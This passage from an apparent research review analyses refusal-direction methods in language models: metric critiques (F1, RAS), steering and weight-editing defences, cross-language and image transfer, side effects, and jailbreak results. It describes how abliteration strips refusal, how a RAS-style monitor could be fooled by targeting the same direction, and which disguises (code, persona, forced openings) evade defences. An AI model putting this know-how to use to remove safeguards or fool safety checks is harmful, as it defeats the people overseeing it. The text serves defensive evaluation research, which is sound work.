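A single judge makes the labels consistent but not necessarily correct. Human labels for a sample of the replies would show whether the model had refused everything or OR-Judge had mislabeled its answers as refusals.

### What a single F1 score hides

LLM-VA's main measure, F1, combines both kinds of error. Answered harmless prompts are true positives (TP), answered harmful prompts are false positives (FP) and refused harmless prompts are false negatives (FN). With $n$ harmful and $n$ harmless prompts,

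$$TP = n(1 - ORR), \qquad FP = n\,ASR, \qquad FN = n\,ORR$$

and therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{2(1 - ORR)}{2 - ORR + ASR}$$

Correct refusals of harmful prompts do not appear as true positives, so the score favours models that answer:

| Model's behaviour | ASR | ORR | Average of the two accuracies | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.67 |
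| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Decides at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Rarely refuses | 60% | 10% | 65% | 0.72 |
| Often refuses | 10% | 60% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Blocks most harm, refuses many harmless prompts | 10% | 45% | 72.5% | 0.67 |

The unmodified models in the LLM-VA study had an average F1 of 0.56, below the 0.67 of a model with no safeguards. The model in the last row also scores 0.67, although it blocks 90% of harmful requests.

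Differentiating the formula shows how unequally F1 treats the two errors. A small increase in ORR lowers the score more than an equal increase in ASR, by a factor of

$$\frac{1 + ASR}{1 - ORR}$$

The factor is 3 when both rates are 50%, and 1.6 when ASR is 25% and ORR is 22%. It is never less than 1, so F1 always penalizes a needless refusal at least as much as a harmful answer. Few developers would choose that weighting for a model that users might ask about weapons.

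The score also depends on the mix of prompts. With $h$ harmful prompts for every harmless one, the denominator becomes $2 - ORR + h\,ASR$, so adding harmless prompts makes harmful answers count for less. Zhang and colleagues combined AdvBench, XSTest and OR-Bench into a set that, judging by their percentages, had about 1,350 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts. On this set, unmodified Mistral-7B had an F1 of 0.79 and unmodified Llama-3.1-8B had 0.71. Mistral answered more than half of the AdvBench prompts and Llama fewer than 1%, but Llama lost more points for refusing harmless prompts.

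ASR and ORR should always appear separately, because combining them into a single number requires a judgement about how much each error matters, and that depends on where the model will be used. Only the separate rates show that LLM-VA's gain in F1 is not just a result of answering more prompts.

### RAS: a safety score from internal vectors

Generating and judging responses is slow, especially for the many modified versions of open models that people publish. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, propose a score that needs neither step. Their refusal alignment score (RAS) measures how far a modified model's activations have moved away from the refusal direction of the official model it came from. The procedure for computing it is called SafeVec:

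1. It runs the official model on 11 safe and 11 unsafe prompts and takes the difference of means at the last input token of each layer. This gives a direction $\hat r_l$ for layer $l$.
2. The researchers choose a run of layers by hand where safe and unsafe prompts separate well, such as layers 22 to 30 in Llama-3.1-8B.
3. For a model $M$, the procedure averages the cosine between $\hat r_l$ and the model's activations over those layers, once for the unsafe prompts and once for 11 jailbreak versions of them. The average of these two results is $s(M)$.
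4. It uses a few modified models with known ASRs to set the scale.
5. It scores new models on that scale without measuring their ASR.

If $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the official model's value, the drop is $d(M) = s_{\text{ref}} - s(M)$, and the score is

$$\text{RAS}(M) = \frac{100}{1 + \exp\left[5\left(\gamma\,\dfrac{d(M)}{b} - 0.75\right)\right]}$$

Here $b$ is a typical drop for an unsafe model, normally the median among calibration models with an ASR of at least 80%. The factor $\gamma$ adjusts for model families in which a given drop goes with an unusually large or small rise in ASR. A higher score means the model has kept more of the official model's refusal signal.

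For the Llama family, $s_{\text{ref}} = 0.238$, $b = 0.378$ and $\gamma = 0.97$. The variant Lexi-Uncensored-V2 has average cosines of 0.064 on unsafe prompts and −0.057 on jailbreaks, so $s = 0.0035$ and $d = 0.2345$. This gives $\gamma d/b = 0.60$ and a RAS of 68. The table applies the same formula to other Llama models that helped set the scale. The last column is the share of harmful requests that each model did not comply with.

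| Model | $s$ | RAS | 100(1 − ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 98 | 89 |
| Configurable-Llama | 0.11 | 89 | 87 |
| Nemotron-Nano | 0.06 | 81 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Uncensored | −0.10 | 35 | 37 |
| Abliterated Llama | −0.17 | 19 | 7 |
| Lexi-Uncensored-V2 | 0.00 | 68 | 6 |

In most rows, the compliance rate and the score agree fairly well, but Lexi complied with 94% of harmful requests and still scored 68. Lexi has lost less of the refusal signal than the abliterated model, whose developer deliberately weakened its refusal direction, but it complies just as often. A model can evidently keep much of the signal and still comply with harmful requests.

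Huang and colleagues tested RAS on 18 other variants, six each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They measured behaviour with HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests in 11 categories, and the SORRY-Bench judge. The correlation between RAS and 100(1 − ASR) was 0.934, and the two measures put 127 of the 153 pairs of models in the same order (83.0%), including 40 of the 45 pairs within a family.

This is good evidence that RAS can separate models with intact safety training from models that have lost it, but weaker evidence that it can detect finer differences. A test set that includes both very safe and very unsafe models will tend to give a high correlation, even if the score can't rank the safe models or the unsafe models among themselves. At least four of the 18 models were abliterated, so their developers had weakened the kind of signal that RAS measures. One Qwen test model also has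 the same name as a calibration model, though the list omits its publisher, so the two may be different models.

The official model of each family has a RAS of 97.7 by definition, so the official Llama and Qwen score the same even though their ASRs are 10.6% and 23.6%. One Gemma variant was safer than the official model, with an ASR of 7.6% against 23.0%, but it had a lower RAS because its refusal signal was weaker.

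For five models, scoring was 3.2 to 80.5 times faster than generating and judging responses, depending on the model family. This comparison excludes the time spent choosing the layers and measuring the calibration models' ASRs. Huang and colleagues recommend using RAS to decide which models to test more closely, not to replace behavioural testing.

### Would the score survive training on the same direction?

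RAS works as a warning sign because ordinary modifications usually weaken both the refusal signal and refusal itself. A method that acts directly on the direction could change one without changing the other. For example, if an activation of length 1 has a cosine of 0.2 with $\hat r$, adding $0.5\hat r$ raises its projection to 0.7 and its length to about 1.2, so its cosine rises to 0.58. The score improves whether or not later layers use the added component to produce a refusal.

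HARC's training comes close to this case. It increases the cosine between harmful prompts and a refusal direction at the token just before the reply, where SafeVec also measures. HARC updates its directions during training while SafeVec keeps the official model's, so the two sets diverge, but their initial overlap could still raise the SafeVec score. Huang and colleagues didn't test any model trained this way, and they say their results don't cover deliberate evasion.

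RAS would be a poor measure of HARC's benefits even without this problem. The official model already scores 97.7 out of 100, so a safer model can gain at most 2.3 points. The score also counts only harmful prompts, so a model that started refusing everything would lose no points. A uniform push towards refusal, such as ROSI's, would probably raise the score.

The score could also be too low if a method produces refusals through a different direction or stops harmful replies only after they begin, since either might leave the original signal unchanged or weaken it. Extracting new directions from the trained model could help in the first case, but scores would be harder to compare because each model would be measured against different directions. The model's replies are the safest evidence about a method that has used a direction as a target.

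### What a sound test reports

A test of a method that aligns internal vectors should report:

- **Unseen attacks.** At least one type of attack should be absent from training, with a separate result for each type. HARC's average would otherwise hide its weakness against requests disguised as code. The number of attempts per request is part of the result.
- **Plain harmful requests.** An edit that stops jailbreaks can still undo refusals that were correct before it.
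- **Borderline harmless requests.** These need labels that several people have checked, given the dispute over OR-Bench. Ordinary questions belong in the test too, since a model that refuses those has a worse problem.
- **Capability.** Tests should include maths and instruction-following, where LLM-VA and RepBend respectively did much of their damage.
- **Repeated runs.** Researchers should repeat the training, with new random seeds and new splits of the prompts, for the competing methods as well as their own.
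- **A checked judge.** People should label a random sample of responses from both the original and the changed model, including some that the judge called safe.

With such a sample, researchers can correct for both kinds of judging error. Let $t$ be the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. If the true ASR is $a$, the measured one is $q = ta + f(1 - a)$, so

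$$a = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

A judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would measure a true ASR of 12.5% as 20%, and the formula recovers the true value. If the judge catches 57% and wrongly flags 43%, the formula's denominator is only 0.14, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes an error of about seven points in the corrected rate. The corrected rate is then too imprecise to use, and people have to label the responses themselves.

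## Do the gains carry over to new prompts, and what else changes?

The gains carry over only in part. LLM-VA's large improvement nearly disappears on benchmarks whose prompts were not used in its training. Steering that reduces needless refusals also tends to make models easier to jailbreak. Refusal directions carry over better. A direction extracted from English text also controls refusal in other languages and, after a correction, in response to images.

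### LLM-VA on unfamiliar benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested their edited models on AdvBench, XSTest and OR-Bench. The average F1 over the twelve models rose from 0.70 to 0.73, compared with 0.56 to 0.77 on new prompts from the training benchmarks. The rise from 0.70 to 0.73 came from two models, Phi-4-4B and Phi-4-15B, and the average over the other ten fell from 0.727 to 0.720.

The reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts, so we can work out how many errors each model made before and after the edit. The harmful prompts in the table include the 520 from AdvBench.

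| Model | AdvBench prompts answered | All harmful prompts answered (of 1,349) | Harmless prompts refused (of 1,500) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58% → 7.69% | 23 → 85 | 666 → 630 | 0.71 → 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.58% → 2.88% | 16 → 26 | 1,114 → 1,141 | 0.41 → 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.42% → 27.31% | 631 → 260 | 103 → 511 | 0.79 → 0.72 |
| Phi-3.5-4B | 2.12% → 6.54% | 46 → 76 | 624 → 593 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
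| Phi-4-4B | 0.58% → 0.58% | 17 → 55 | 808 → 268 | 0.63 → 0.88 |
| Phi-4-15B | 0.19% → 0.77% | 27 → 29 | 990 → 725 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.19% → 0.38% | 17 → 30 | 766 → 754 | 0.65 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38% → 3.65% | 46 → 84 | 341 → 277 | 0.86 → 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00% → 0.77% | 30 → 37 | 294 → 245 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.96% → 2.31% | 37 → 41 | 597 → 498 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96% → 0.96% | 28 → 30 | 599 → 552 | 0.74 → 0.77 |
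| Qwen3-14B | 0.19% → 4.81% | 31 → 45 | 545 → 704 | 0.77 → 0.68 |

LLM-VA is meant to reduce both harmful answers and refusals of harmless prompts, but on these benchmarks it did not reduce both in any model. Nine models answered more harmful prompts and refused fewer harmless ones, Mistral did the reverse, and Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B got worse on both. In Phi-4-15B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, harmful answers rose by only two to four prompts, which could be chance, so their lower refusal counts are a real improvement.

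On the new prompts, the edit made Llama-3.1-8B refuse less and Mistral-7B refuse more. Llama answered 3 AdvBench prompts before the edit and 40 after it. Its F1 hardly changed, because 36 fewer needless refusals offset 62 more harmful answers across the three benchmarks. Mistral answered half as many AdvBench prompts as before, but its refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts rose from 7% to 37%. On the training benchmarks, Llama had mainly refused too much and Mistral had mainly answered too much. The edit corrected these tendencies, and that correction carried over to the new prompts better than any improvement in telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

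The share of AdvBench prompts answered rose in nine models, stayed the same in two and fell in Mistral. Some increases were as small as one prompt (Qwen2.5-3B), but five exceeded two percentage points. This may be because the edit replaces a component's old answer signal with its harm signal. Unedited Llama already refused 517 of the 520 prompts, so a replacement that was right 95% of the time would still make it less safe.

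The competing methods transferred no better. Their reported F1 scores average 0.70 for AlphaSteer+, 0.69 for AlphaSteer, 0.64 for SCANS and 0.54 for VectorSteer, so none clearly beat the unmodified models. The worst case was Qwen3-4B with AlphaSteer, which answered 34% of AdvBench prompts, up from 1%.

Poor transfer has three main explanations. Benchmarks may define harm differently. The vectors may track wording or format that accompanied harm in the training prompts but does not elsewhere. Or a change along one direction may interfere with other behaviour because the directions overlap.

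### Different definitions of harm

Zhang and colleagues favour the explanation based on definitions, because many of OR-Bench's "harmless" labels are disputable. These labels matter a good deal for their F1 scores, because OR-Bench supplies 1,319 of the 1,500 harmless prompts.

Mistral's results somewhat support the explanation. If the disputed prompts count as harmful, many of its new refusals on OR-Bench would be correct. On the safe half of XSTest, where the labels are less disputed, its refusals rose much less, from 7 to 19 out of 181. Some of these added refusals are still errors, since few people would call those prompts harmful.

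Differences in how "harmful" is defined can't explain the results on AdvBench, because its requests are blunt enough to count as harmful under almost any standard and the same judge model labelled the replies before and after the edit. Researchers could measure how much of the OR-Bench result comes from such differences by relabelling its prompts with the criteria used for the training data and scoring the same replies again.

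### Surface features: the case of images

A direction can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without representing harm. In the LLM-VA study, the harmful and harmless training prompts came from different datasets. A classifier could do well by recognising the style of each dataset, and test prompts from the same sources would not reveal this. Zhang and colleagues did not test for this problem, but experiments with images show a similar one more directly.

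D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, extracted refusal directions from text and used them to steer models that also accept images. They asked the steered models to caption safe and unsafe pictures. At most layers, the models refused more of the unsafe ones, so the text direction carried some information about images. But at one layer of Gemma 3, steering made the model refuse to caption 96.4% of the safe pictures.

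In Gemma 3, safe and unsafe images both projected strongly onto the refusal direction, because the activations contained a large component that images share in general and that pointed towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this component by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, which have no safe or unsafe content. Subtracting this average, $\mu$, from each activation separated safe from unsafe images much better.

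Suppose the projection onto the refusal direction is 5 for a safe picture and 8 for an unsafe one, and the average for coloured images is 6. Both projections are positive, so a method that steers whenever the projection is positive would push both pictures towards refusal. Subtracting the average gives $-1$ and $2$, so the method would then push only the unsafe picture.

Their method, MARS, works this way. For a refusal direction $d$ of length 1, the rule is in effect

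$$x' = \begin{cases} x + \rho(x)\,d & \text{if } (x - \mu)\cdot d > 0 \\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the distance from the centred activation to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted text prompts and one for refused ones. The projection decides only whether to steer. The distance sets the size of the push and keeps the result within a region that the text examples cover. MARS steers at one layer, which it also selects without unsafe images.

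The table gives results before and after steering. MMMU is a test of knowledge and reasoning about images.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy | Unsafe video requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% | Not reported |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% | 28.8% → 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% | 4.7% → 11.9% |
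| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% | 28.8% → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% | 26.2% → 78.2% |

The gains on unsafe images are large in every model, even though training used no unsafe images. AdaSteer, which is also fitted to text, raised refusal of unsafe images by less than 5 points in each model. The refusal counts come from matching typical phrases, so they may include some mistakes. However, a safety classifier also rated more of the steered models' replies as safe on a separate set of image jailbreaks. Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its MMMU accuracy, although D'Incà and colleagues describe the side effects on this model as modest.

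Without the step that subtracts the image component, refusals of safe images rose from 7.3% to 99.2% in Molmo2 and from 10.3% to 63.9% in InternVL, but only from 1.3% to 4.0% in Gemma. This is the best evidence for the surface-feature explanation, because a correction that contains no information about harm removed most of the false refusals. The effect on LLM-VA may be smaller, because two text benchmarks differ much less than text and images do.

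### Other languages

Refusal directions transfer between languages with less correction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Before any steering, how often models complied with the harmful ones depended heavily on the language:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Korean | Yoruba |
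|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma's activations reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions from German and Thai worked about as well. Removing a direction from German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance to around 90% or more in the languages where the models normally refuse. The direction therefore controls refusal across languages and is not just associated with English refusal phrases.

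Wang and colleagues tested only harmful prompts in these experiments. Steering a model toward refusal on every prompt can reduce compliance to 0% by making it refuse everything, so the results do not show that the English direction helps a model distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in another language.

To measure that distinction, they used the silhouette score. If $a$ is a point's average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the other group, the score for that point is

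$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. For harmful and harmless prompts in Llama, the average score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. Scores in Qwen and Gemma were also highest in English, though only slightly in Gemma.

On this basis, Wang and colleagues argue that models share a refusal direction across languages but recognise harm less clearly outside English, which leaves them open to jailbreaks. Their silhouette scores fit this explanation only loosely. Yoruba scored 0.32 in Llama, higher than German, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. They suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a tight group that is poorly separated from the harmless ones, which can still give a moderate score. If so, the silhouette score does not reliably measure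 how well a model recognises harm.

A vector alignment method that ties refusal to the harm signal can use the refusal direction shared across languages, but its refusals would be less reliable in a language where the harm signal is weak. This is a prediction, since neither the LLM-VA study nor the HARC study reports results by language.

### Steering that passes the familiar tests

A method can also look safe because the tests resemble its training data. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, examined steering that aims to reduce over-refusal, and checked three things besides its success:

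- **General specificity:** whether the model keeps its fluency and its scores on knowledge and maths tests.
- **Control specificity:** whether it still refuses plainly harmful requests like those used in fitting.
- **Robust specificity:** whether it still refuses those requests when a jailbreak prompt comes first.

They tested five steering methods on four models, with 256 training prompts. All five methods included some protection for correct refusals. One of them, partial orthogonalisation, computes a false-refusal direction $f$ from harmless prompts that sound dangerous and a true-refusal direction $t$ from harmful ones. It then removes the part of $f$ that lies along $t$ (scaled to length 1),

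$$f' = f - (f \cdot t)\,t$$

and removes $f'$ from the model's activations. The other methods add a vector fitted partly to examples of the model refusing harmful requests.

The table shows the range across the five methods. Changes are in percentage points, and "safe" means a safety classifier did not flag the reply.

| Model | Change in OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe on plain harmful requests, unsteered | Change after steering | Safe under jailbreaks, unsteered | Change after steering |
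|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −21 to +57 | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2 to +38 | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2 to +31 | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +15 to +20 | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

Knowledge, maths and fluency changed little, except that one method cut Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points. Safety on plain harmful requests fell significantly in only a few cases, but safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. With partial orthogonalisation, for example, Llama-3.1-8B answered essentially every OR-Bench prompt, up from 43%. Its safety fell by only 3 points on plain harmful requests, but from 55% to 30% under jailbreaks.

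The test combined each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 jailbreak prompts, so its 2,500 cases are not independent. A different set of jailbreaks could give a larger or smaller drop. Still, the pattern is consistent across models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Goyal and Daumé examined activations to explain this. In Qwen, a jailbreak prefix moved harmful requests towards the region of harmless ones, and steering then made the model more likely to answer prompts in that region. The toy model that refuses when a projection exceeds 2.5 shows why ordinary tests can miss this. Suppose a plain harmful request has a projection of 4.0, the same request with a jailbreak has 2.9, and an over-refused harmless question has 3.0. Subtracting 0.6 lowers the harmless question to 2.4, so the model answers it, and the plain harmful request to 3.4, so the model still refuses it. But the jailbroken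 request falls to 2.3, and the model now answers it.

This account supports the surface-feature explanation, since the prefix changes how the model represents the request without making the request any less harmful. However, the evidence for the account is a two-dimensional plot of high-dimensional activations, and jailbreaks don't all have the same effect. The persona prompts that Chua and colleagues studied still activated the harmfulness direction, while requests disguised as code did not.

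All of these methods push models towards answering. Methods that mainly strengthen refusal, such as HARC, may not share their weakness. LLM-VA also pushes towards answering when it edits a model that refuses too much, and its results on Llama-3.1-8B are worse in one respect, because harmful answers increased even on plain requests.

### Interference from vectors made for other purposes

Steering can affect refusal even when its purpose is unrelated to safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, studied vectors that adjust traits such as openness or the tendency to hallucinate. They applied these vectors to six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests.

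On plain requests, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points, but one vector raised it from 4% to 42% in Qwen2.5-14B. Combining steering with simple jailbreaks produced changes ranging from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise. A trait's name did not reliably predict its effect, and some vectors with no obvious connection to safety made models refuse more.

A vector's cosine with the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each model, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line

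$$\text{change in attack success rate per unit of steering} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, r)$$

to the results under one type of jailbreak. The cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in Qwen2.5-3B. The slope $\gamma_1$ was about $-37$ in Llama-2-7B and $-181$ in Qwen2.5-14B. In the Qwen model, a vector with a cosine of $-0.1$ would therefore be expected to raise the rate by 18 points more per unit of steering than one at right angles to the refusal direction. In Llama, the difference would be about 4 points.

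The slopes were steeper in larger Qwen models, so a small overlap may have a larger effect as models grow. Judging by the reported significance levels, each line was fitted to only about nine vectors per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the overlap causes the change by removing the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction and repeating the experiment. On average, the change in attack success shrank by 11% in Qwen2.5-3B and by 15% to 25% in the other models. For instance, the average change in Qwen2.5-14B shrank from 20.6 to 17.4 points under the type of jailbreak used for the fitted lines.

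This is evidence of interference, but most of the effect remained. If overlap with a single refusal direction were the whole cause, removing that overlap should have removed nearly all of the change. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors also overlap with other directions that control refusal, or that later layers turn part of the vector back into a refusal signal. Either could explain why the cosine predicts the effect well even though the overlap accounts for only part of it. Hewitt's objection that adding two directions need not combine their effects is another reason not to treat a cosine as a complete account of what a vector does.

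Interference can also affect harmless requests. In the Qwen models, a vector pointing away from the refusal direction reduced needless refusals, while one pointing along it increased them sharply. Depending on the vector's direction, steering therefore reduced either needless refusals or compliance with harmful requests and increased the other, much as deliberately steering along the refusal direction does.

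### Changes beyond refusal

Most studies of safety directions measure refusal and a few general abilities. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured a wider range of effects with 17 datasets in seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and factuality, and moral and political judgement. Social behaviour included sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user) and attempts to prolong a conversation.

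One study steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five methods, each time targeting harmfulness, hallucination or bias. Two of the methods remove a difference-of-means direction, and one of these then adds back the average amount of that direction found in a reference set. The other three add a vector derived from multiple-choice prompts or principal component analysis.

To summarise the side effects, Siu and colleagues define entanglement as the root mean square of the changes on datasets outside the target area. If $y_d$ and $y_d'$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering, and there are $n$ such datasets,

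$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d' - y_d\right)^2}$$

Changes of $+8$, $-6$, 0 and 0 points give an entanglement of 5, although the average change is 0.5. Squaring the changes prevents gains and losses from cancelling, but it also counts improvements as side effects.

Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. Entanglement in the most affected area was above 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models, and individual social behaviours deteriorated by as much as 76%. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2%.

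The effects were hard to predict from one model to another. Steering models to answer harmful requests made them more sycophantic, but it made expressed prejudice and moral judgement much worse in Llama and hardly changed them in Qwen. Reducing hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. The results of steering models to answer harmful requests do not show what would happen when a defence steers them to refuse.

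Siu and colleagues also divided each method's improvement on its target by its entanglement. For harmfulness, the two methods that remove a direction had ratios between 4.5 and 9.4. For hallucination, only 2 of the 15 combinations of method and model had a ratio above 1, so the side effects were usually larger than the gain. Four of the 15 ratios were negative, all in Gemma, where the steering made hallucination worse.

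To limit side effects, the researchers by default rejected any direction that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried replacing the check with CAST's conditional switch. For harmfulness, the switch kept the full effect of unchecked steering and brought entanglement close to the default level. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold.

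Conditional steering still interfered with refusal. When Siu and colleagues used it to stop Llama from contradicting the text it was given, the model also became more likely to answer harmful requests, more openly prejudiced and worse at moral judgement. Li and colleagues also found that vectors made for other purposes can weaken safety.

The ability tests for LLM-VA and HARC focus on skills such as maths, but reasoning was the area least sensitive to steering in the comparison by Siu and colleagues. Good scores on such tests therefore don't rule out changes in sycophancy, prejudice or political answers. Siu and colleagues did not test weight edits or fine-tuning, and we don't know whether LLM-VA and HARC cause such changes.

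## Where do attackers and reasoning models defeat these methods?

HARC and LLM-VA tie a model's refusals to its harm signal, so they offer little protection against harmful requests that don't produce that signal. An attacker who knows the defence can search for such requests, and one who has the weights can retrain the model. Reasoning models are harder to defend because they may decide whether to answer while writing out their reasoning, after these methods have read the prompt.

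### Harm that the model does not register

After HARC's training, the activations for requests disguised as code remained among those for harmless prompts in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. This held for both prompt and reply activations.

Chua and colleagues' explanation is that the loss can only strengthen an existing projection, because its gradient grows with the activation's component along the direction. Code-disguised requests start out nearly orthogonal to both prompt directions, so on this account they produce almost no gradient.

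The formula for the loss doesn't support this. The gradient is largest when the activation is at right angles to the direction, which is where the code-disguised requests start. For an activation $h$ with a cosine of $p$, the gradient's size is $\sqrt{1 - p^2}/\|h\|$, so it falls by only 13% between $p = 0$ and $p = 0.5$, where the loss for harmful prompts switches off. For example, with an activation of $(0, 2)$ and a direction of $(1, 0)$, the gradient of the cosine is $(0.5, 0)$, which points along the direction.

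Two experimental results also count against the explanation. The automated rewrites began with a negative projection onto Llama's harmfulness direction but still moved into the harmful region. And adding the prompt loss to training on refusal text and the KL term lowered the attack score on code-disguised requests from 0.390 to 0.270 in Llama and from 0.490 to 0.270 in Qwen. With 100 prompts per attack, the drop in Llama might be due to chance, but the drop in Qwen is too large for that.

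A more likely explanation is that the training data contained nothing similar to these attacks. Chua and colleagues checked that none of the training prompts came from the test sets for their four attacks. The data may still have included some disguised requests, but most of the harmful prompts were plain. An attack that never appears in training contributes no gradient of its own, whatever its cosine, so any protection against it has to carry over from other prompts.

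How much carries over depends on how similar the prompts look to the layers being trained. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. One training step of size $\eta$ changes the matrix by $-\eta\, g x^{\top}$, which changes the output for another input $x'$ by

$$-\eta\,(x \cdot x')\,g$$

Suppose a harmful training prompt has the input $(1, 0)$. Training on it would change a persona prompt at $(0.8, 0.6)$ by 80% as much as the training prompt, and a code-disguised request at $(0.1, 0.99)$ by 10% as much. Training on a harmless prompt at $(0, 1)$ would change the disguised request by 99% as much as the harmless prompt. Because HARC trains harmless prompts to have no harm signal, training on ordinary conversations would keep the disguised request from gaining one in this example.

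Fine-tuning on the same refusals without HARC's other losses also failed to generalize to code-disguised requests. It raised their attack score from 0.350 to 0.455 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.505 in Qwen, while sharply lowering the scores for the other three attacks. A direct test would add disguised requests to HARC's training set and change nothing else. If the disguised requests still didn't move, the training data could not be the whole explanation.

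As a related remedy, Chua and colleagues propose including such requests when computing the directions. Either change would help mainly with disguises the developers already know about.

It is also unclear how strongly the model represents harm while it answers these requests. Chua and colleagues measured a weak but distinct harm signal in the original models' replies, yet they also describe both the prompts and the replies as fully benign to the model. For the original models, the measurement is better evidence than that description, and a defence could use the signal by monitoring the reply. If an attack removed the signal from the reply as well as the prompt, nothing would be left to trigger refusal, and Chua and colleagues list this case as an open problem.

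### Attackers who know the defence

A fixed attack uses prompts written or generated without regard to the defence being tested. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the prompts until they get past it. The success rate of fixed attacks is only a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve, because they can try every fixed attack and then improve on it.

Neither LLM-VA's developers nor HARC's have tested their method against adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues leave such tests to future work, and Chua and colleagues say that strong claims about deployment should wait for them. The HARC tests used prompts that each attack's developers had already released. PAIR normally revises a request in response to the target model's replies, so testing its released prompts measures how well old prompts work against HARC, but not how well PAIR would do if it could keep revising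 them against the HARC model.

Chua and colleagues hope that linking the signals will make either one enough to trigger refusal, so that an attack has to suppress both. Zhang and colleagues warn that the link may itself be a new weak point.

Both could be right, depending on how closely the harm and refusal signals are linked. Suppose an attack hides the harm signal on 30% of prompts and the refusal signal on 40%, independently. If either signal can trigger refusal, the attack succeeds on $0.3 \times 0.4 = 12\%$ of prompts. If refusal depends only on the harm signal, as it does at a component edited by LLM-VA, the attack succeeds on 30%. Training the two signals to rise and fall together moves a model from the first case towards the second, because hiding one signal then tends to hide the other, and perfectly aligned signals would act as a single safeguard.

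### A gradient-based attack on a state-space model

The nearest evidence about attackers who use a model's internals comes from a different kind of model. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, built a defence for Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. Such models have no attention. Each layer keeps a running state $s_t$, updates it with every token, and computes its output $y_t$ from it:

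$$s_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, s_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, s_t + D\, x_t$$

The number $\Delta_t$ controls how much the current token writes into the state, and the model then adds $y_t$ to the residual stream. The defence works like CAST, but it uses a linear detector and adds the refusal direction to $y_t$ instead of to the residual stream.

The source of the direction mattered more than where the researchers added it. A direction computed from the layers' outputs cut attack success to 6.0%, whether they added it to those outputs or to the residual stream. A direction computed from the residual stream produced broken text at the same strength.

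The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded with and without the defence.

| Type of attack | Prompts | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening to the reply | 200 | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Fictional framing | 200 | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Persona | 200 | 81.5% | 30.0% |
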